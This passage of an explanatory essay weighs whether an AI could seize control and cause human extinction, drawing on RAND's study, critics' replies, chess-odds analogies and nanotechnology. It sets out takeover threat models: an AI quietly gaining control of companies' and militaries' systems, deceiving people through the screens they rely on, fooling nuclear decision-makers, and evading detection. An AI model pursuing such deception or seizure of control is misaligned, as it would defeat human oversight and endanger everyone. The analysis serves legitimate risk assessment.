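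At the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robot arms mix and heat powders to make new materials. In 2023 its designers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed the data and concluded that it hadn't made any new materials. They attributed the error partly to software that had misread the measurements. The robots could follow a recipe, but the system couldn't reliably identify what it had made. Chemists can correct such a mistake within months, but an AI working in secret would have nobody else to check its results.

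Factories need less human attention if they make the same thing every day. Since 2001 the Japanese company FANUC has run production lines on which robots build other robots, sometimes unattended for up to 30 days. People still deliver the parts, repair breakdowns and set up the line for a new product. An AI's easiest way of getting something made would probably be to send a design to an ordinary factory and pay for it like any other customer, but it would then depend on the factory's staff not asking what the thing was for.

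### Robots and weapons

Robots would let an AI act without persuading or paying anyone. Many already exist, but the most numerous kind is also the least adaptable.

| Machine | How many | Reliability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | about 4.7 million in factories in 2024 | very high on one fixed, repeated task | usually tens of thousands of dollars, plus installation |
| Humanoid robots | roughly 13,000 shipped in 2025 | over 99% of parts placed correctly in a trial at a BMW factory, according to the robot's maker | about $6,000 for a small model, $20,000 for one meant for homes |
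| Small attack drones | more than 2 million made in Ukraine in 2024 | 60–80% fail to reach their target | about $500 |

Most useful jobs have many steps, so a robot can be reliable at each step and still often fail at the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a repair with 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A robot that could recover from its mistakes, as a plumber does by picking up a dropped screw, would do better than this.

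Humanoid robots are improving fast in some respects. When they first ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes, with people changing its batteries. A year later the winning time was just over 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. Their hands are further behind. Robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so companies are buying footage of people doing housework (Komando, 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*). In October, HUMXN, which sells such data, began paying for plumbing and electrical jobs in homes in three American cities so that it could record them (HUMXN, 2026). Since companies are still collecting examples of household repairs, they are probably some way from selling a robot that can maintain a power station.

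Unusual events cause trouble even for robots that normally work well. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road while they waited for human staff to confirm what to do.

Using weapons takes less dexterity than making repairs, and a drone doesn't have to survive its attack. In Ukraine, cheap drones have caused a large share of the casualties on both sides. Most have a human pilot, but software increasingly steers the last part of the flight after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Soldiers still carry the drones to the front, charge them, arm them and launch them. An AI that hijacked a stock of drones would therefore need either soldiers who believed its orders were genuine or machines that could do the soldiers' work.

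### "Stuxnet, not Skynet"

The slogan "Stuxnet, not Skynet" stands for the argument that an AI wouldn't need exotic technology to defeat humanity, because a good enough strategist could do it by combining drones, hacking, robots and other known weapons. Stuxnet was a real computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while showing technicians normal readings. GeekWire calls it an alleged attack by the US government and Israeli hackers. Skynet is the military computer in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity with nuclear missiles and an army of robots.

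The argument starts with an AI that advises the company that built it. Its advice is good, so the company relies on it more and more. Meanwhile, the AI secretly gains control of rival companies' systems. Governments and businesses that refuse to use such AIs fall behind those that do. This pushes governments and businesses to hand over more of their factories and armies, perhaps faster if the AI encourages them to fear one another. Eventually people, like the technicians in Iran, depend entirely on screens to know what is happening, and the AI controls those screens. By the time it attacks, it commands most of the weapons, and the attack itself may be undramatic. The whole process could take 20 years.

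A Ukrainian attack in June 2025 gives some support to the claim about ordinary weapons. Ukraine hid 117 small drones in lorries and sent them deep into Russia with drivers who apparently didn't know what they were carrying. The drones attacked four air bases and destroyed or damaged bombers worth many times as much as the drones. Good planning let Ukraine do serious damage to a nuclear power with cheap weapons, but the planning took about 18 months, and the war went on afterwards much as before.

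Other attacks on physical systems have had similar results. Stuxnet ruined about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and carried on enriching uranium. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and working the switches by hand. The largest disruption was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most organisations recovered within days, often by having someone restart each machine in person.

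In all these cases the system stopped working and people repaired it. A takeover would require the AI to keep such systems running for its own purposes, for months, while people tried to take them back. An attacker has to succeed only once to cause a blackout, but an AI running a power grid would have to match supply to demand every second, get fallen lines repaired and keep the repair crews obedient or deceived. People would also have another chance to notice every day. Nothing that AI agents had done by late 2026 came close to this. The Hugging Face swarm was well organised, but it directed only computers.

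People don't always notice, though. In 2024 American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June 2026, and the public learned of it only in September. Intruders can evidently keep hidden access for a long time if they do little with it, but using it to give orders is much more conspicuous.

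The best reply to this objection is that people would give the AI control of most of these systems, so it wouldn't have to seize them. If an electricity company installed an AI to run its power grid, repair crews would follow the AI's instructions as part of their jobs, and nobody would find it suspicious that it was still in charge a year later. The difficulty of directing stolen systems for months therefore protects people well against an AI that breaks in, but much less against one they have put in charge. How much less depends on whether they keep the staff, manual switches and independent sources of information they would need to take back control.

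## Whether known weapons and hazards could kill everyone

An AI that ran power grids or commanded drones could kill a great many people, but extinction requires something that reaches everyone. The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and extreme changes to the climate. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that such a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every kind of environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it.

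### How few survivors would be enough

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 survivors. Each additional nine in the percentage, as in 99.999%, would divide that number by ten.

| Share killed | Survivors | A population of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | a little more than Europe |
| 99% | 82 million | Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | a little less than Switzerland |
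| 99.99% | 820,000 | San Francisco |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Andorra |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | a small town |

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, wrote in *Scientific American* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some genetic evidence suggests that populations this small can survive for a long time. Hu and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) estimated that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding adults roughly 900,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years, though other geneticists dispute this.

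The survivors' location matters as well as their number. Those early humans were skilled foragers who lived close enough together to find mates. If 8,200 people survived in groups of five or ten on different continents, most groups would probably die out. But survivors would inherit tools, seeds and books, and many people alive today grow or catch most of their own food.

Humans and their close relatives have also survived natural disasters for a very long time. Based on that record, one study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimated the chance of extinction from natural causes at below one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century. That is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, but much less so about an intelligent enemy, which could search for survivors.

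### RAND's search for a way to do it

In May 2025 Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published the RAND study that Vermeer led, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

They then tried to prove themselves wrong. For nuclear war, disease and climate change, they worked out whether the hazard could kill everyone, not just make society collapse, and what an AI would have to do to cause extinction that way.

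One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't establish that AI is safe, because the three people looking may have missed one. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario might be quite likely to work without being certain to. The study is therefore more informative about the obstacles it identified than about the overall risk.

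### Nuclear war and famine

The RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give an AI a role in the decision to launch. An AI might trick the people who make that decision, either with false stories about an enemy's intentions or with false technical data. Or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

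Part of the reason is that starting a nuclear war is difficult. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND concluded that strict safeguards prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that this could change if governments brought AI into the decision or if AI broke into the systems involved. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI could still deceive those humans. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm partly because the system showed only five missiles, and anyone trying to deceive him would probably have made it show hundreds.

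Vermeer also argued that, regardless of safeguards, launching every nuclear warhead in the world would probably leave survivors. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Spread evenly over the 48 million square kilometres used for crops and grazing, each warhead would have to contaminate about 4,000 square kilometres. Bombing the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteorite impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. An AI would also struggle to launch all the warheads, because only about a third were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases in early 2025.

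Most of the deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could rise above the level where rain washes it out, dim the sun for years and ruin harvests. This is known as nuclear winter. In a 2022 study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The second figure is roughly three-quarters of humanity, which would leave about two billion survivors at today's population. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted that fires would send up less soot and have milder effects.

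Even the worst of these estimates falls far short of extinction. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had modelled the same amount of smoke as Xia's worst case, said in 2012 that the chance of it killing everyone was between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named two threats with "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear war followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports these findings. The commission considered both threats unlikely. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), its co-chair Natalia Kanem called the risk "non-zero", which would be true even of a chance of one in 100,000. The commission's findings don't necessarily contradict those of RAND's team, which called extinction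 from nuclear war implausible but didn't rule it out.

The commission's figures for AI add little to the evidence. It reported that "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the chance of AI-driven extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while AI specialists put it at 3%. Anderson traced both numbers to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 survey, which ended before ChatGPT appeared.

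### Engineered disease

RAND's team took disease more seriously than nuclear war, though a natural pandemic would be very unlikely to kill everyone. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilize nearly everyone it reached. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knew of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

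Someone designing a disease wouldn't be limited to what nature produces. Vermeer wrote that designers could probably make a disease nearly 100% lethal, and that AI could help an attack reach the whole world quickly. But in the full study, the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, though they couldn't rule it out.

The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off once they understood that a disease was killing everyone who caught it, and an attacker would have to reach every one of them. Isolation worked in American Samoa in 1918, where the governor kept ships away and nobody died of influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship from Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation failed at a Chilean base in Antarctica, which COVID-19 reached in December 2020. A community would have to keep everyone out for as long as the danger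 lasted, perhaps without imported fuel or medicine, but humanity would survive if even a few communities managed it.

Experts disagree widely about the odds. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Snyder-Beattie and Millett considered the likelihood of extinction caused mainly by an engineered disease "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next century. Ord's figure also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

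### What developers and official bodies say about AI and biology

AI could make such work easier. The RAND team wrote that recent progress "has the potential to transform the design of synthetic pathogens", though they expected people, not an AI acting by itself, to oversee and carry out an attack. Companies and governments have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a chatbot could help someone with modest training make a weapon that caused mass casualties. A model could give such a person a lot of help and still fall far short of making extinction possible.

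In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give such help. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July as a precaution, though it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that several developers took similar steps in 2025. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas.

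An experiment in a real laboratory gave less alarming results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of those without it completed the main tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing what to do evidently isn't enough to be able to do it by hand. However, the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and models have improved greatly since the trial in the summer of 2025. A trained biologist might also get much more out of the same advice than these novices did.

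People seem to be asking for such help. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its AI for research that could have led to biological weapons. ABC News reports that one request was about making a virus more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such research can also lead to better vaccines and treatments, which makes it hard to refuse every dangerous request without refusing useful ones.

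The risk of extinction depends on whether AI can remove the obstacle that RAND identified. Better biological knowledge might help an attacker make a disease deadlier, but it wouldn't help them reach a fishing village that had stopped letting boats land. That would take people or machines that kept working while the rest of society fell apart. AI might also help defenders spot an outbreak sooner or develop a vaccine faster, though a vaccine helps only if factories are still running to make it.

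### Deliberate heating of the planet

The scenario that came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis was the release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough to kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But Vermeer wrote that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. Even isolated islands would be affected, because they share the same atmosphere. The Sociable quotes the team as calling this "a true extinction threat".

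RAND's team said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. An AI would have to organise manufacturing on an enormous scale and conceal both the work and its purpose. Secrecy would be very difficult. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned industrial gas were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than reported. They soon traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell. At 13,000 tonnes a year, releasing 300 million tonnes would take more than 20,000 years.

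The planet would also take years to heat up, which would give people time to close the factories and perhaps cool the Earth artificially. The plan would therefore probably fail while people still ran the world's industry, but it would be much more dangerous if they no longer did.

### Four requirements

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction by any of these routes:

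1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
4. the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

The second and third largely match the premises about acting through machines and through people. The fourth, self-sufficiency, helps make extinction possible because, on RAND's account, the first attack would leave survivors and the AI would have to keep running long enough to find them. Heating the planet might be an exception, because gases already in the air would go on trapping heat after the AI had shut down.

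An attacker could also combine hazards. The RAND team pointed out that a disease wouldn't need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the places where survivors had gathered. If two hazards each kill a share of people independently, the number left is:

survivors = population × (1 − first share killed) × (1 − second share killed)

If two hazards were independent and each killed 99% of people, 8.2 billion × 0.01 × 0.01, or 820,000 people, would survive. If each killed 99.99%, 82 would. But the hazards wouldn't be independent. People on a remote southern island would be among the most likely to escape both an epidemic and a nuclear war, so the second hazard would kill a smaller share of the first one's survivors. However, the RAND team noted that a small population without hospitals or trade would be more vulnerable to the next bad harvest or natural disaster, so extinction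 might come decades after the attack.

The team considered extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody deliberately tried to cause it, and difficult even then. Vermeer still called it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposed halting AI development because people care about its benefits and the danger is uncertain. He suggested reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent heat-trapping gases, watching for pandemics and paying for AI safety research, all of which would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone.

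### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that warns the public about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the study had asked the wrong question. RAND's team had calculated how hard it would be to kill everyone directly, but conquerors rarely kill all their opponents. They show enough strength to end resistance and then do as they like with the people they rule. The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The country, with 9 million people, then surrendered. An AI that had taken control this way could later cause extinction by any means and at any pace.

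The Dutch surrender is a weak precedent for all of humanity surrendering. The German army had already overrun much of the country, and the Dutch government carried on from London with powerful allies. People also surrender because they expect to live. They would gain nothing by surrendering to an AI that they knew meant to kill them, so to get them to surrender, the AI would have to hide that intention or not yet have it.

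The larger point still holds, because most of the obstacles RAND found depend on people being able to resist. Isolated communities protect the species only while nobody has the time and machinery to visit every one. Secrecy would no longer matter if governments could not act on what they discovered. A ruler with a thousand years could also use methods far too slow for a surprise attack.

One reader who commented on the Observatory's reply wanted a concrete example of how an AI would do it. Another objected that losing control of AI wouldn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The answer to the second reader was that a ruler can order some people to make weapons or kill others, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control wouldn't need to hurry.

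Genocides support both sides of the argument. Nazi Germany murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews within a few years, mostly by simple means. Many of the survivors had fled abroad, found people willing to hide them, or lived until the Allied armies arrived. After a worldwide takeover, people would have no foreign country to flee to and no army coming to rescue them.

The Observatory also complained that an advanced AI wouldn't be limited to the three hazards RAND chose, and that RAND's researchers had tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible, but it isn't evidence that a better method exists, and people can at least check each step of RAND's scenarios.

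If the Observatory is right, though, killing everyone is the easier part, and nearly all the difficulty is in taking over, which RAND didn't try to assess. An argument that AI would cause extinction then also needs a reason why an AI that had taken over would want people dead, or would do something that killed them.

### Whether an AI in control would let people live

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research separated deaths during the takeover from deaths caused by what the AIs did afterwards, such as expanding their industry until there was no room for people. He warned that the subject was very speculative. Many people might die during the takeover, for instance if killing them was the quickest way to end their resistance. But once the AIs were secure, keeping people alive would take a very small share of what they owned, so even a faint concern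 for human survival might be enough for them to do it.

Leaving the Earth alone does seem a small sacrifice for an AI that could collect the rest of the sun's light, since the planet intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of it. Paul Christiano made a similar argument in online exchanges in 2023. He suggested that AIs trained on human behaviour might pick up a slight regard for other beings' wishes, as people have, and that even a very slight regard would be enough for them to spare humanity. In his post on "doom" the same year, he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. By those estimates, most people would survive about half of takeovers, and a takeover that killed most people would not necessarily kill everyone.

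Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to this argument in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is about $77, yet Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who points out how little he would miss it. Having plenty isn't in itself a reason to give some away, so an AI with an open-ended goal, for which more energy is always better, would use Earth's share of the sunlight too, unless it cared about people for some other reason. Yudkowsky thinks present training methods would be very unlikely to instil that care in a form that kept people alive and well.

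People might also die as a side effect of the AI's actions, for instance if it changed the Earth's environment on a huge scale, as ÓhÉigeartaigh suggests. RAND's finding that nobody would cause extinction unintentionally doesn't rule this out, because it applied only to the three hazards RAND studied, in a world that people still controlled.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggest that the heat from ever-growing industry might do it. A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If machines release extra heat equal to a fraction *x* of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, then, ignoring complications such as melting ice, the surface warms by about:

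rise in °C = 288 × ((1 + *x*)^¼ − 1)

Here 288 is the Earth's average temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. People now use about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use doubled nine or ten times, it would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight, and the planet would warm by about 7°C. After two more doublings the rise would be about 25°C, which hardly anyone could survive outdoors. This applies to energy from sources such as nuclear fusion or solar panels in space, but much less to panels on the ground, which mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

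At today's pace of growth, those doublings would take centuries. An economy run by machines that could build more machines might grow much faster. An AI running such an economy could avoid the heat by moving its industry into space, but only if it wanted to and did so early enough.

The burden of sparing people therefore depends on when the AI has to decide. For an AI with access to the whole solar system, the Earth is a tiny share of the available resources. For one still confined to the Earth, sparing people is a considerable burden, because farming takes up about a third of all land and people might build a rival AI if they kept their computers. Greenblatt's argument is strongest for an AI that is already secure and has plentiful resources, and Yudkowsky's is strongest for one in a hurry. An AI that wanted to remove only the threat could confiscate the computers, which would require far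 fewer deaths.

An AI with a faint concern for people might also preserve the species while letting nearly everyone die. Humans consider the mountain gorilla saved, with about a thousand animals living in a few protected forests. An AI that cared about humanity roughly as much as humans care about gorillas might let billions die and keep a few thousand people in a reserve.

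## Methods that no one can yet describe

RAND's team could test only hazards that people already understand, and the Existential Risk Observatory objected that an advanced AI might find others. Many supporters of the extinction argument go further and think that nobody needs to know the method, because people can be confident of losing to a much better opponent without knowing how they will lose.

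### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people can predict that an advanced AI would win a conflict without being able to predict how. The usual illustration is chess. A beginner playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The introductory page *AI can win a conflict against us* adds that anyone who could reliably predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, would be as good as Carlsen.

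In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict where the car will stop, provided you know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough and knows the city. Yudkowsky insists that such a prediction has real content because it can be wrong. For example, the prediction that Kasparov will win a chess game is false if he draws or loses.

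Chess players can even put a number on it. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, then, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

For a gap of 800 points, *d*/400 is 2, so the weaker player's expected score is 1 ÷ 101, or just under 1%. That is about one point from 101 games, perhaps through two draws. Carlsen is rated about 800 points above a good club player, and the chess program Stockfish is rated about 700 points above Carlsen.

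The formula doesn't use the moves, but it does require a record of earlier games, and nobody has one for humanity against a superintelligence. It also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. An AI attempting a takeover would start far behind, because people would own the armies, the power stations and the computers it ran on.

### Giving up pieces

Chess players have long evened up games by having the stronger side start without some of its pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pen name, tried this against the chess engine Stockfish 14. titotal's rating is about 1100, which by the Elo formula gives roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning an equal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by exchanging pieces until the extra queen was decisive. When Stockfish lacked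 only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one. titotal concluded that at some point a lack of resources defeats any amount of skill, and that it would be hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm".

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence," based on a chess calculation. If a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, losing a queen should cut the program AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and any grandmaster should beat it easily.

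Later results make this look too simple. Stockfish picks its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play from a position that a perfect opponent would win. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for handicap games. A contributor explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that Leela trains by playing hundreds of thousands of games a piece down against a network that imitates human players. It learns to keep the position complicated and wait for human mistakes.

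Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) give the results of such games.

| Program | What it gave up | Opponents | Speed | Program's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | queen | titotal, rated about 1100 | untimed for the human | 1 win in 10 games |
| Leela | rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | slow | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
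| Leela | rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50 | blitz, about 3 minutes each | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Leela | queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | blitz, about 3 minutes each | lost 14–20 |

In the slow games, the human players competed for prize money and had at least 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% for accuracy when Stockfish checked their moves. Several other grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but Xiong was the only player to finish ahead, and he lost more games than he won on his first day. In blitz, a player now needs to be close to international master strength to break even against Leela without its queen, so titotal would probably lose nearly every game.

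How much missing material skill can overcome depends on how well the stronger side knows the weaker side's mistakes and how long the weaker side has to think. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the Leela programs, estimates that with a rook missing, Leela plays about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games. An AI that acted much faster than people and had learned from a vast record of human behaviour would have both advantages. But Leela practised playing from bad positions hundreds of thousands of times, and an AI couldn't rehearse a takeover like that. People would also have the option of unplugging the AI, which the rules of chess don't allow.

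Players also found it fairly easy to draw with Leela, because it repeated moves when it was far behind. A draw would be enough for people facing a hostile AI, because they would only need to keep what they had.

titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology, none of which exist in chess, would all favour the more intelligent side. Chess players at least know that a game has started. A commenter in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* made the opposite argument, that the real world is so chaotic that greater intelligence might pay off only on average over a long time, and not in one particular struggle. A brilliant meteorologist can't forecast the weather a year ahead much better than anyone else. This is a real limit on long, detailed plans. It matters less to someone who can keep adjusting, as the friend driving to the airport does on finding a road closed.

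An AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to defeat them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish badly misjudges, though it beats every human. Similar blind spots in an AI would help people only if they found them in time and could steer the conflict towards them.

### Machines built atom by atom

The usual example of an unfamiliar method is molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1981 that designed proteins could lead to machines that position molecules with atomic precision. He developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). His machines would press each reactive molecule into a chosen place, which researchers call mechanosynthesis, rather than mix huge numbers of molecules and let them collide at random, as ordinary chemistry does. A microscopic factory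 that could build almost anything could also build another factory. If the number of factories doubled every hour, one would become a billion in 30 hours.

In Yudkowsky's standard example, a superintelligence designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same time. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would do this or something more effective.

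*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that living things show such machines to be possible. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. Evolution also requires each small change to be immediately useful, a limit engineers don't have, so better designs than nature's probably exist. The supplement says that inventing them looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge", with a fairly short period of testing. It adds that the book's case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and the book's takeover story doesn't use it.

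The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he raised two objections. A machine's "fingers" would be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them around the place where a reaction happens. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes part of a 2003 exchange with Drexler, in which Smalley argued that controlling a reaction this way would take "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes mostly work in water, which he thought would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make.

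Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says the machines would guide ordinary chemical reactions by controlling how molecules meet. He now thinks AI has overcome the difficulty of designing proteins, which held up his original route for 40 years. But he says the chain of developments still needed "remains long", with several generations of materials and devices to come.

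titotal reviewed the laboratory record in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a collaboration to build a molecular factory from diamond-like materials, and they hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. Nearly everyone involved worked on theory. One of their simulations showed Smalley's stickiness in action, since a tool that was meant to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface pulled them off again in four runs out of five. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. It was so hard to get an image of the surface that they couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked.

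titotal called the research "fairly dead" and guessed that at its current pace, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. titotal also doubted that AI would speed it up dramatically, because accurate simulations can take weeks and somebody still has to prepare the samples. The trouble with diamond supports this view. Years of calculation about the best tool had not revealed that nobody would be able to see the result.

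The field revived less than three years later. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had used mechanical force to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, who all work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The team stood small tool molecules upright on one surface and lowered a flat silicon chip onto one of them. The molecule left its two carbon atoms on the chip, and the team moved to a fresh molecule for the next pair. They drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and also stacked pairs on earlier ones to make chains of four atoms. Each type of step succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time.

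*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, shows how the team dealt with stickiness. The team's original tool held its carbon pair almost exactly as strongly as bare silicon would. It left the carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. After the team redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Smalley had identified a real problem, but in this case chemists could solve it by choosing which bond would break first.

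The work in both papers is still very far from a factory. The carbon work took place at −269°C in a laboratory microscope, and Future Timeline (2026) calls wider applications "a distant goal". One of the simple gears in *Nanosystems* has about 3,500 atoms. If a machine placed them in pairs and got each pair right 99.9% of the time, it would finish about 17% of its gears without a mistake (0.999^1750), so it would need a way to correct errors. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards this by removing stray silicon atoms. A machine that copied itself would also have to find its own materials and energy, which neither team attempted. The results show that titotal was too pessimistic about the first step, but they are little evidence about the steps that matter for extinction.

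### Adding up many routes

Suppose molecular nanotechnology turned out to be impossible. A commenter in *For FAI* argued that this would hardly matter, because it is just one of a dozen technologies a superintelligence might use and at least one of them would probably work. The strength of this reply depends on whether the routes can fail separately. With invented figures, if there are five independent routes and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is:

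1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%

Now suppose that all five routes first require the same step, such as getting hold of a laboratory without anyone noticing, and that this step has a 20% chance of success. If each route has a 10% chance once the AI has taken that step, the total is:

0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08, or about 8%

Adding more routes can't raise this total above 20%. The unknown methods are therefore only as independent as the things they require. An AI would have to test and make a new weapon, a new disease or a new kind of machine without people stopping it, so these methods share a step even though they sound very different. A method that needed no laboratory would avoid that step and belong in a separate calculation. Nobody knows the real probabilities or the number of routes. Someone who assumes 20 independent routes instead of five gets 88% without any new evidence.

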